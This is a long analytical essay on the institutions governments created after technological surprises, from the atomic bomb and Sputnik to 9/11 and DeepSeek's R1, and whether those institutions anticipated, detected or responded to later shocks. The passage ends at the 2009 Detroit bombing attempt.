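# How governments built institutions after technological surprises, and whether they worked

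## Technological surprises and the institutions that followed them

A technological surprise is a development in technology, or in how people use it, that overturns decision makers' planning assumptions and forces a major response. Since 1945, governments have often answered such surprises by building new institutions. The United States created the Atomic Energy Commission in response to the atomic bomb, and NASA and the military research agency DARPA (originally ARPA) in response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. It created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test artificial intelligence models. Most well-documented cases are American, but Britain, the European Union and the United Nations have also built such institutions.

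Governments that founded institutions after a technological surprise usually promised that nothing similar would surprise them again. Whether they kept that promise is harder to judge than it seems, because people mean quite different things by "surprise" and by "worked."

### What makes a surprise

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution paper, defines a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. An unforeseen technology doesn't qualify if no plan assumed its absence. The development also has to surprise a decision maker responsible for the policy in question, and it still counts if more junior officials or people outside government expected it.

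Langan Riekhof and Lin's main example is R1, an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It was good enough to compete internationally, and it shocked policymakers in Washington who had assumed that China could not build such systems at scale. Most AI researchers were not surprised. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the paper, signs had been visible for months in Chinese academic papers, patents and commercial activity. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame limited contact between officials and researchers, and a failure to imagine that Chinese engineers, whom US export controls had cut off from the best chips, would write software that got more out of the chips they had.

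The "major response" part of the definition is odder, since it makes a development strategic partly because leaders choose to treat it that way. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that this makes the label somewhat discretionary. A shock that a government did little about is left out. A study of the institutions that followed surprises therefore covers the occasions when leaders decided to act, which may not be the occasions when action mattered most.

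The paper classifies surprises by when they occur in a technology's life. Sometimes the science itself is new. The discovery in 1982 of prions, infectious proteins that carry no DNA or RNA, eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. Sometimes everyone expects the technology but misjudges when it will arrive. People may also find a new use for a familiar device, as when hobbyists' camera drones became artillery spotters and small bombers in Ukraine. A technology may spread surprisingly fast. American households took almost 70 years to adopt the electric light, while smartphones and AI language models spread across the world far more quickly. Unexpected harm may appear late, as when asbestos, a useful industrial material, turned out to cause cancer. Langan Riekhof and Lin add a sixth type, in which several technologies combine. The internet reached ordinary people only because personal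 computers and smartphones had spread as well.

Military planners classify technological surprises differently. The National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026), a chapter of a study on US Army research, uses four types from the Defense Intelligence Agency's warning office: a major breakthrough, a secret advance that comes to light, progress faster than expected, and a new application of existing tools. Secret advances have their own category, but fast civilian spread and late side effects do not. This is understandable for an army, which worries about opponents who hide things. Langan Riekhof and Lin think the larger risk now lies in unplanned uses and slow systemic effects, often with no hostile actor behind them. They give examples but no count, so this remains a judgement about the future. It matters for institutions because a body designed to find a rival state's secret laboratory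 is poorly placed to notice a product on open sale.

### The event, the date or the author

Surprises that look similar in the headlines can come from quite different errors. The atomic bomb itself came as a surprise to nearly everyone in August 1945. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president that April.

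American analysts took it for granted that the Soviet Union would get the bomb, but its first nuclear test, on 29 August 1949, came earlier than they had predicted. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum that the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent to Truman in July 1948, called mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the test came at least five years ahead of estimates, but they cite this memorandum, whose most probable date is just under four years after the test. A History News Network post gives the gap as one to four years, which fits the memorandum better.

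Sputnik was a surprise because the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States did. The Soviet government had announced that it would try, and experts expected a launch. The US government had also announced a satellite, and was so sure of the Navy's Vanguard rocket that it had ordered the Army to stop its competing project (Lehman 2016, *"Sputnik-like" Events*). Nobody had prepared the American public for coming second. The satellite itself had no immediate military use.

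What a government should build after a surprise depends on what failed. Better estimates might have helped with the Soviet bomb, but they would have done little about Sputnik, because experts had forecast it roughly correctly and leaders had misjudged how the public would react.

### Why 11 September belongs among the cases

The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved no new technology, as the hijackers used ordinary airliners. Langan Riekhof and Lin classify them as surprise attacks, alongside Pearl Harbor. A strict definition of technological surprise could therefore exclude them.

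The September 11 attacks still belong in this section because the definition covers new uses as well as new devices, and flying an airliner as a guided missile was a new use. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the official US 9/11 Commission report, describes the possibility of such an attack as "imaginable, and imagined". In August 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among its scenarios but judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

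A further and probably better reason is that the case shows whether an institution built after one surprise detects the next when it comes from a different kind of enemy. That question applies to every body in the table below. After Pearl Harbor the US government spent decades developing methods to warn of a surprise attack, most of them aimed at the Soviet Union. The Commission concluded that against al-Qaeda these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried."

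### The main cases

| Shock | Year | Body created | Its fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian owner for the US nuclear programme (1946) | Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| First Soviet nuclear test | 1949 | A rebuilt estimating organisation at the CIA (1950); the Air Force's detection office already existed | The detection office grew and became the Air Force Technical Applications Center; the CIA's new structure lasted |
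| Sputnik | 1957 | ARPA and NASA (1958); a science advisory committee in the White House (1957) | Both agencies still operate; President Nixon ended the committee in 1973 |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident | 1979 | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own policing body; a stricter NRC | Both still operate |
| Iraq's hidden weapons programmes | 1991 | UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a corps of inspectors | Inspectors left Iraq in 1998; the Security Council replaced the body in 1999 |
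| 11 September attacks | 2001 | Department of Homeland Security (2002 law); Director of National Intelligence and National Counterterrorism Center (2004 law) | The department still operates; the director's office announced deep staff cuts in 2025 |
| Anthrax letters | 2001 | Project BioShield, a fund to buy medical countermeasures (2004); the development agency BARDA (2006) | BARDA helped to pay for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 |
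| Rapid progress in AI | since 2023 | AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States (2023); the EU's AI Office (2024) | Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025; the American one has changed its name twice |

Two of the institutions in the table existed before some or all of the surprise they are paired with. The Air Force had its detection office running before the Soviet test, and the test brought it money. The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991 as part of the terms that ended the Gulf War, and the scale of what Iraq had hidden emerged largely through UNSCOM's inspections.

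Three Mile Island and the anthrax letters are also less obvious examples of technological surprise than Sputnik. The letters, which killed five people in the autumn of 2001, carried a long-known biological agent. The surprise was that the sender came from inside the defence programme, since the FBI eventually traced the letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open while the control room instruments showed it closed, and part of the reactor core melted. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that operators could not see the core losing its water because the designers had assumed the pressure vessel would always be full, as it was in normal operation, and had seen no need for a gauge.

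### Five things "worked" can mean

People who praise or condemn these bodies often have different achievements in mind. An institution may have anticipated a development, by knowing of it or judging its likelihood well, early enough for someone to act. It may have detected something that had already happened, or responded well, with money, staff and legal powers ready when the warning came. It may also have calmed the public or simply survived.

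The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test within days, although the CIA had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. On 3 September 1949, five days after the explosion, an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, traces that success to an order of September 1947 that made the air force responsible for a detection system. Officials such as Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the system as insurance against an "atomic Pearl Harbor", however likely analysts thought a Soviet bomb was. On 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates repeated its forecast that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

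The split between detecting a test and anticipating it reappeared half a century later. Burr points out in *Documents on the U.S. Atomic Energy Detection System* that in May 1998 CIA analysts missed the signs that India was about to test nuclear weapons, while the Air Force's seismic stations recorded the tests as they happened. The same history includes a success in 1964, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk was able to announce China's first test several weeks before it took place, partly because satellites had photographed the site. Detection instruments can therefore help anticipate a test if there are visible signs beforehand and somebody interprets them correctly.

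Responding to a surprise is also a separate achievement. After Sputnik, the Pentagon sped up its Polaris missile submarines by cutting in two an attack submarine already under construction and adding a section for missiles. Lehman estimates that this put them on patrol in 1960, whereas a new design would have taken until 1965. Some of the best capacity to respond came from a project that the Army's superiors thought redundant. The first American satellite, Explorer I, went up less than four months after Sputnik, but only because the Army had kept its own launch options open after Washington put its programme aside.

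None of that did much for public confidence. Explorer I weighed 31 pounds, against more than 1,100 for the second Sputnik, and Lehman judges that it had only a limited effect on opinion. Three Mile Island is a clearer example. The roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the NRC holds that the reforms afterwards made American reactors significantly safer. The NRC is judging its own work, though the list of changes is long and concrete. It also reports that public fear and distrust increased. Public fear can rise even as an institution makes people safer, and presumably the reverse can also happen.

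Survival is the easiest result to check but the weakest evidence that an institution worked. The Office of Reports and Estimates did not last beyond 1950. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that its failure over the Soviet test was the main specific reason for the reorganisation, and that its failure to foresee the Korean War also counted against it. Its most consistent message, that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, has held up well in later research, but the office got no credit for it. Its successors lasted much longer, yet the timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, shocked the United States again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

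The American AI body is a current example of an institution that has survived but is weak. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

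Of the five results, anticipation is the main test of a body meant to prevent the next surprise, though the other four should be considered alongside it. There is a reasonable case for putting response first, since Lehman thinks that some surprise is inevitable, and Langan Riekhof and Lin quote the investor Warren Buffett's line that predicting rain doesn't count and building arks does. But preparing a response takes time, and anticipation provides that time. The 9/11 Commission observed that a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor, and that by the time everyone sees the danger it may be too late.

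Anticipation is also the easiest of the five to claim after the fact. A false alarm does not count as anticipation. In 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and after the invasion American forces found no evidence of them. Even when an estimate is honest, people can disagree about whether it anticipated the event. A few weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that he did not think the agency had been taken by surprise, since its error was only "a few months". He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the estimates. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the later date that the estimates had called most probable.

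## Finding out what had failed

Hillenkoetter and McMahon were arguing about whether the CIA had failed at all. Officials and legislators have the same argument after most surprises, and a government that gets the answer wrong is likely to build the wrong institution. To locate a failure, it helps to ask whether anyone collected the information, whether the people who had it shared it, whether analysts read it correctly, whether someone with power believed it, and whether anyone had prepared a response. Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. More spies and sensors help if nobody collected the information, but not if a president read the warning and disagreed with it.

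### Sputnik: a warning that reached the president

The Soviet Union announced its satellite plans in the summer of 1955, giving US officials more than two years' notice before Sputnik's launch on 4 October 1957. Both governments had tied their satellites to the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces the American estimates. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific analysts moved the earliest date to late 1956 or early 1957, if Moscow made an all-out effort. By March 1957 the agencies had concluded that Soviet engineers could do it that year and would probably make "a major effort to be the first".

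US intelligence did not know exactly when the Soviets would launch Sputnik. On 5 July 1957, CIA director Allen Dulles told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to give even a probable date. Twelve days later, a CIA report quoted a Soviet scientist who expected a launch in September or October. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the agency, recalled urging the head of an intelligence committee to warn policymakers that summer. He refused because he believed nothing the Soviets said in public, and she bet him a case of champagne that he was wrong. The committee issued its memorandum after the launch. Page told this story years later, and her dates are about two months earlier than the earliest report Ryan and Keeley could find.

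The missing memorandum probably changed little, because President Eisenhower already knew its substance. His advisers had also told him how the public might react. The National Security Council's satellite policy of May 1955, which he approved, predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country launched first. Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose." The administration still preferred Vanguard, although the Army had offered a satellite a year sooner. Eisenhower wanted to keep work on military rockets secret and uninterrupted. He also wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish that one country's spacecraft could pass over another's territory, clearing the way for spy satellites.

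Eisenhower therefore believed the warning about the launch but dismissed the warning about its effect. He also had little to offer the public when the launch came. His best reassurance was secret. He knew from U-2 spy plane photographs that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. In November 1957 Dulles suggested he reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined. Few in Congress could defend him, because the CIA had told only a handful of senior members about the satellite. Ryan and Keeley doubt that more detailed intelligence would have changed his approach.

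Both of them worked for the CIA and published their verdict of an intelligence success in its journal. The National Security Archive (2020), a research group that collects declassified documents, is much harsher, holding that the United States missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including Sputnik and the first intercontinental missile tests. The two views are closer when the satellite and the rocket are considered separately. Analysts knew that a satellite was coming, but they knew far less about the missile that would carry it. When Moscow announced a successful intercontinental missile test in August 1957, the CIA's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it to Congress. The United States had therefore mainly failed to collect enough intelligence on missiles, which had greater military importance than the satellite. Washington's best-known responses,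 ARPA and NASA, addressed the lost space race.

### 11 September: trouble at every stage

The 9/11 Commission sorted its findings into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Its evidence also supports an unfavorable answer to each of the five questions.

American agencies had collected a good deal of information before the attacks. In January 2000 CIA officers watched al-Qaeda members meet in Malaysia and learned that one of them, the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar, held a visa for the United States. *Spying Blind* (Zegart 2007), a study of the CIA and FBI, recounts that the CIA put him on the State Department's watch list only on 23 August 2001, nineteen days before the attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, could have identified a second hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, from its own database, but its staff saw their job as answering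 requests and nobody had asked them to look.

Information sharing was worse. The 9/11 Commission listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot, and five of them involved the CIA not passing information about the men at the Malaysia meeting to the FBI. The FBI did little better internally. Its acting director first heard on 11 September that his agents had arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist taking flying lessons, although the CIA's director had known for weeks. But the Commission thought that watch-listing Mihdhar and Hazmi would probably not have stopped the attacks by itself, since neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the United States.

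The Commission called the failure to read the information correctly a failure of imagination. The warning methods that officials never tried against al-Qaeda require analysts to think through how an enemy might attack, list the telltale signs, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities. Applied to airliners, the first step would soon have shown that al-Qaeda lacked someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die, making flight training a sign to watch for. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote that Osama bin Laden might be sending terrorists to American flight schools. In August the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Neither changed the level of warning, because nobody had drawn up a list of signs to watch for.

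Presidents Clinton and Bush told the Commission that they had understood bin Laden was a danger. The Commission doubted that they grasped how many people he might kill, or how soon. The intelligence agencies had not made the danger easy to judge. Their last formal estimate on terrorism before the attacks, in 1997, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences. Even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, who had warned about bin Laden most insistently, asked colleagues a week before the attacks to imagine a strike that killed "hundreds".

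The government was also poorly prepared to strike al-Qaeda or stop an attack. General Hugh Shelton, the country's most senior military officer, developed as many as 13 options for striking the group and recommended none of them. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the president's rules on when to fire. No mechanism existed for getting those rules, and the exercise ended without a solution.

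An article in Responsible Statecraft (2021) defends the intelligence agencies. They had identified bin Laden's group as the leading security threat to the United States by early 2001, so the article counts 11 September as a strategic success and a tactical failure. Ryan and Keeley make a similar distinction for Sputnik, between knowing that an event is coming and knowing when. The distinction is fair, but strategic success is a low standard for a warning system. The four-step method was meant to turn a general alarm into specific things to look for, and that step was missing in 2001.

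### DeepSeek's R1: a surprise in plain sight

Learning about R1 did not require spies. In December 2024, a month before releasing R1, DeepSeek published a technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1. The failure was in sharing information between researchers and officials. Langan Riekhof and Lin group R1 with Sputnik and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons as cases in which the surprised side had expected or judged the opposite of what proved true.

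They also list reasons why a leader may be surprised despite a warning. It may have come too early or seemed improbable, more immediate threats may have crowded it out, or it may not have suited the leader's agenda. Any of these could fit R1. Historians can use memoranda and testimony to decide between such explanations for Sputnik and 11 September, but most of those records for R1 are not public, so the diagnosis rests on expert judgement.

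Improvising a response was also hard. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no government could reverse the release. If the diagnosis is right, a larger secret intelligence-gathering programme would have helped Washington less than a few people who read Chinese research and could get senior officials to listen.

### Signals and noise

The three cases look clearer now than they did at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter explained why in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her study of Japan's attack on the American fleet in December 1941. She distinguished signals, which point to the coming event, from noise, which is everything else, including reports that point convincingly somewhere else. In late November 1941, American officials knew that a Japanese attack was near and judged Southeast Asia the most likely target. They also had intercepts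 showing Japanese interest in Hawaii, but nothing marked those as the ones that mattered. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote, in a passage the Commission quotes.

The volume of material makes this hard. Clarke told the Commission that there were tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorist threats. If there were 100,000 and only one was real, a very good analyst who wrongly flagged one in a hundred of the rest would still pass on about 1,000 false alarms along with the real one. Collecting more reports only adds to the volume unless someone has decided beforehand what to look for.

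### Betts, Zegart and what reform can repair

The political scientist Richard Betts (1978) was more pessimistic. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, he argued that no reorganisation can eliminate intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow a failure fade with time. He blamed leaders more than analysts, because leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

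He objects that each of the usual cures replaces an old error with a new one. A Senate committee found that American decision makers had misjudged the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they focused on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. In October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, officials had mostly made the opposite mistake, disregarding raw warning signs that contradicted finished analysis. A rule that corrected one of these mistakes would have encouraged the other.

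Warning more readily has drawbacks too. Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than they did that October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost so much credibility that he could not sway his colleagues in October, when he was right. A good warning can look like a mistake if the attacker learns that surprise is lost and calls off the attack. And someone who never warns can have an excellent record. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and was "only wrong twice." Nearly thirty years later, Betts still recommended small steps, and the Federation of American Scientists (2007) reported his warning that ambitious corrections may do more damage than they repair.

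Amy Zegart accepts that every system will sometimes fail, but argues that American intelligence before 2001 was nowhere near the limit that Betts describes. Between 1991 and 2001 a dozen major unclassified studies proposed 340 changes to the intelligence agencies. The agencies fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268. In 2001 only 6 per cent of FBI staff worked on counterterrorism, and weeks before the attacks an internal FBI review gave failing grades to all 56 of the bureau's US field offices. Zegart blames cultures that resisted new tasks, promotion rules that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure in which nobody could match money to priorities. Her plainest example is the delay over Mihdhar. The CIA had no training programme and no settled procedure for putting terrorists on watch lists, because its Cold War work had rarely required either.

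In her account, leaders also matter less. Clarke and Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, credited daily White House meetings with preventing attacks around the millennium celebrations. But Diana Dean, the customs inspector who caught Ahmed Ressam in December 1999 on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport, had received no special alert. She stopped him because she recognized from her training and experience that he was behaving oddly.

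Zegart has no example of an agency that reformed and then did better. She first planned to compare how well different agencies had adapted to the end of the Cold War, but dropped the idea when senior officials told her that none had done particularly well. The count of ignored recommendations shows that the weaknesses were well known, which is strong evidence against the excuse that nobody could have seen them, but it can't show how many failures the reforms would have prevented. Reform was also difficult after the attacks. Robert Mueller, who took over the FBI a week before them, had political backing and urgent reasons to modernise its computers, but more than three years later its new case file system had cost $170 million and did not work. Zegart offers this as proof that organisations matter more than individuals. It also supports Betts's account of how reforms fare.

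Betts denies that failures can be eliminated and Zegart claims only that there could be fewer, so their positions are closer than they look. They disagree about how much of a given failure can be fixed. Money, training and clear duties can improve how governments collect and share information and prepare responses. Interpreting ambiguous evidence and persuading a leader are much closer to the limits that Betts describes. Sputnik was mostly a failure of persuasion. Before 11 September there were many failures of both the fixable kind and the kind closer to those limits, and overlooking the watch list was probably among the easiest to fix.

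### How inquiries go wrong

Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws a paradox from Betts's work. Accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet major failures happen anyway. An inquiry will therefore nearly always find a missed warning, and finding one proves little by itself. A 1995 report from the Philippines, in which a captured terrorist described a plan to fly a plane into CIA headquarters, looks damning today, but it reached the agency among thousands of others. Zegart guards against hindsight by relying on what reformers wrote before the September 11 attacks, which is a better test than searching old files for a warning that proved correct.

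Hindsight can also make a forecast look better than it was. After Sputnik, the CIA took pride in its March 1957 estimate, until an internal review pointed out a year later that analysts had said only that the Soviets were able to launch a satellite, not that they would.

An inquiry's terms can also determine who gets blamed. The commission on the Iraq weapons estimates that President George W. Bush appointed in 2004 had no authority to examine how policymakers had used them, so it could fault analysts but not investigate whether leaders had wanted a particular answer. The 9/11 Commission had a wider remit and criticised both Clinton's and Bush's policies, but it faced a political difficulty. Paul Pillar writes in his National Interest article *Unintelligent Design* that its leaders described their main priorities as keeping good relations with the victims' families and avoiding partisan splits.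 Pillar is hardly neutral, since he had been a senior official in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which the Commission criticised. But a body with five members from each party does have a reason to prefer organisational faults, which can't be blamed on anyone in particular. Zegart sees the opposite bias in the press and in Washington, where each party blamed the other's president and few people studied the agencies.

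Sometimes an inquiry leads to a reform that was already being pursued. In response to the 9/11 Commission's report, Congress passed a law in December 2004 that created a Director of National Intelligence. Congress had already tried to strengthen central control of intelligence in 1996, and *Evolution of Intel Reform*, a participant's account, begins with a long-running struggle between the CIA and the Pentagon. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a comment on the Commission's work, praised it as a whole but judged it weakest on intelligence reform, the part getting the most attention. In a book summarised by the Hoover Institution, the federal judge Richard Posner called the Commission's analysis superficial and thought that it exaggerated the benefits of centralising control. According to a milder Hoover article, the law brought some needed changes, but its main reforms did not necessarily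 follow from the lessons of the attacks.

The Commission did have one strong piece of evidence for stronger central control of intelligence. In December 1998 George Tenet, the CIA's director and the nominal head of all the intelligence agencies, wrote of al-Qaeda, "We are at war," and ordered that no resources be spared. The head of the NSA thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. A director with real control over budgets might have changed that. It is much less clear what such a director could have done about the cable that reached the CIA from Bangkok in March 2000. It reported that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and nobody at the agency noticed it.

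## Choosing between a new agency, a merger and a coordinator

George Tenet's ignored order of 1998 was a reason to give somebody more power over the intelligence agencies, but it did not show how to do so. A government that finds authority too scattered can create a new agency, merge existing ones, or leave them in place and put a coordinator above them. The United States has tried all three. It founded NASA in 1958 and merged 22 bodies into the Department of Homeland Security under a law of 2002. In 2004 it put a Director of National Intelligence over the spy agencies, with a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in the director's office to pull together what they knew about terrorism. The heads of these bodies had very different resources under their control.

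| Body | Money | Staff | Information | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | Its own budget, starting at about $100 million a year | About 8,000 people from an existing research body | Its own research; the armed forces kept their rocket work at first | Very little disruption |
| Homeland Security | Its own budget, now about $60 billion a year plus disaster aid | Everyone in the 22 bodies, more than 170,000 people | What its own agencies gathered; the CIA, FBI and NSA stayed outside | More than two decades of management trouble |
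| Director of National Intelligence | Draws up the joint intelligence budget but can move little of it alone | About 2,000 in January 2025, many of them on loan | Reports from all the agencies | An extra layer, and quarrels with the CIA |
| NCTC | Part of the director's budget | Analysts, many on loan | Every agency's terrorism databases | Confusion over who had to follow up a lead |

### NASA: old laboratories under new management

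NASA opened on 1 October 1958, three days before the first anniversary of Sputnik's launch. Hardly any of it was new, because Congress had built it on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a federal research body whose oldest laboratory, Langley in Virginia, dated from 1917. According to NASA's own history, the new agency took over three NACA laboratories and two small test sites, with 8,000 employees and a budget of $100 million a year. Employees kept the same jobs when NACA became NASA, and their managers had spent at least eight months preparing for the change.

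Officials had also considered giving the space programme to the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission, a private contractor or a new department of science. Nelson Rockefeller, who chaired Eisenhower's committee on government organisation, argued for NACA. The official history *Birth of NASA* describes how Eisenhower then divided the leadership between an administrator from outside NACA and a deputy who had run it. The administrator, T. Keith Glennan, was president of an engineering college and a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission. The deputy, Hugh Dryden, oversaw the science.

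Glennan had his own money and staff from the first day, but he was short of large rockets. NASA took over parts of the Army's space work by the end of 1958, but the Army kept Wernher von Braun's team, which had launched Explorer I, until 1960. The Soviet Union was first again in April 1961, when it put Yuri Gagarin into orbit three weeks before NASA flew its first astronaut. President Kennedy responded with the Moon programme. NASA's budget rose almost 500 per cent between 1961 and 1964 and peaked at nearly 4.5 per cent of federal spending, according to TechCrunch's *Can America meet its next Sputnik moment?* (2021).

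NASA clearly succeeded as a response to a technological surprise, putting astronauts on the Moon in 1969. How much its organizational form contributed is harder to judge, because few agencies ever get that much money. The form can safely be credited only with letting the engineers work without interruption. NASA could also do its task largely with its own staff and contractors. It didn't have to get secrets from rival agencies or tell a president what Moscow would do next, so it offers less guidance on building a warning service than its fame suggests.

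### Homeland Security: 22 agencies in one department

The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003. It included border inspectors, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the new airport screeners and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its secretary could give orders to all of them, which no coordinator can do. But the merger left out the FBI, the CIA and the NSA, the agencies that had lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi. Congress had wanted the department to piece together intelligence on terrorism, a job the 2001 attacks had shown was not being done. Within days of the department's opening, President Bush announced a separate threat centre under the CIA's director to do that job. It became the NCTC the next year.

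The merger's drawbacks are easiest to see in the "high-risk list" of the most troubled government operations, kept by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO put the new department's creation on the list in 2003 because the department had to turn 22 agencies, several of which already had serious management problems, into one (*DHS Management*). In March 2025, the department's computer systems and financial management were still on the list (*Department of Homeland Security*, 2025).

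That is a long time, but the entry did get narrower. It first covered the department's whole transformation, and by about 2020 GAO was crediting the department with better purchasing, computing, finance and personnel management while noting that much remained to do. The department still had 459 open GAO recommendations in March 2025, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a trade-press summary. GAO has made thousands of recommendations to this very large department, so the figure is less bad than it sounds. GAO also reported that the department's cybersecurity agency had not assessed its methods for sharing warnings with the companies that run critical infrastructure, so it could not say which ones worked. That gap matters more here than the total, because the department was created largely in response to agencies' failure to share warnings.

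Hurricane Katrina, which killed well over a thousand people in August 2005, was the merged department's first major test. Forecasters predicted where the storm would strike more than two days before it hit, and a year earlier FEMA had paid for an exercise simulating a hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The response was dreadful despite these warnings. Critics blamed the merger. FEMA's head had once reported directly to the president, but now answered to a secretary preoccupied with terrorism, and the department had moved some of FEMA's disaster preparedness work to other offices. In 2006 Congress returned that work to FEMA and limited the secretary's power to take it away again.

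Lawmakers evidently thought the merger had done damage. They may have been right, but FEMA had also been slow after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. The city and state governments made serious mistakes in 2005 too. Katrina is good evidence that a merger does not by itself produce a capable response, but weaker evidence that the merger caused the failure.

Defenders of the Department of Homeland Security can point to the border, where a single force now does the work of immigration, customs and agriculture inspectors who used to belong to three different departments. A merger could help there because the inspectors already worked in the same buildings and checked the same travellers. It is much harder to see what the Coast Guard and the Secret Service gained from each other. The department's leaders also had to answer to 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress, by the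 9/11 Commission's count, because Congress had merged the agencies without merging its own oversight of them.

### The intelligence director: responsibility without command

The 9/11 Commission wanted a national director who would manage the intelligence budget and oversee the agencies. Congress created the post but protected the departments that owned the agencies, above all the Pentagon, which houses the NSA and several others. The director could draw up the joint budget but, without a department's consent, could move only sums below $150 million and below 5 per cent of that department's intelligence money in a year. The law also required the president to ensure that the director respected the legal authority of department heads. The director has a research agency, IARPA, but does not run any spies, satellites or listening stations.

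*Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, a history of the office by Curlee and Feinberg (2026), lists the director's remaining powers. The director sets priorities for collecting intelligence, manages the president's daily briefing and oversees the National Intelligence Council, the senior analysts who write the agencies' joint estimates. Many of the office's published directives simply tell the agencies to write their own policies. Julia Curlee spent 20 years as a CIA analyst, and the CIA lost its leading role when Congress created the director's position, so she isn't a neutral source. But other former officials also describe the office as weak.

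So the office's influence depended on who held the post. Curlee and Feinberg judge the first director, John Negroponte, largely successful, thanks to his experience and his skill at bureaucratic fighting. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the third director, claimed the right to choose the chief American intelligence officer in each foreign country, a role the CIA's station chiefs had always held. His predecessors had wanted the same power but judged that they would lose a fight for it. Blair took on a CIA director who was close to both the president and the vice president, and lost in front of the agencies he was supposed to lead.

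The best-documented gain came from a directive on analytic standards. It required the agencies to use a common vocabulary for probability and to train their analysts in it, so that a reader could compare the CIA's "likely" with the Pentagon's. Curlee and Feinberg call the improvement modest and note that Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, had set out similar principles in 1949. Still, a coordinator can impose a shared vocabulary without controlling the agencies' budgets, and no single agency would have had much reason to do it.

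### Fourteen failures before the Detroit flight

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off explosives hidden in his clothing as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam came in to land at Detroit. The device burned without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had already reported his fears about him to American officials in Nigeria. The NCTC faced nearly the same problem that had defeated the agencies in 2001, and the government again let a dangerous man board a plane despite having information about him.

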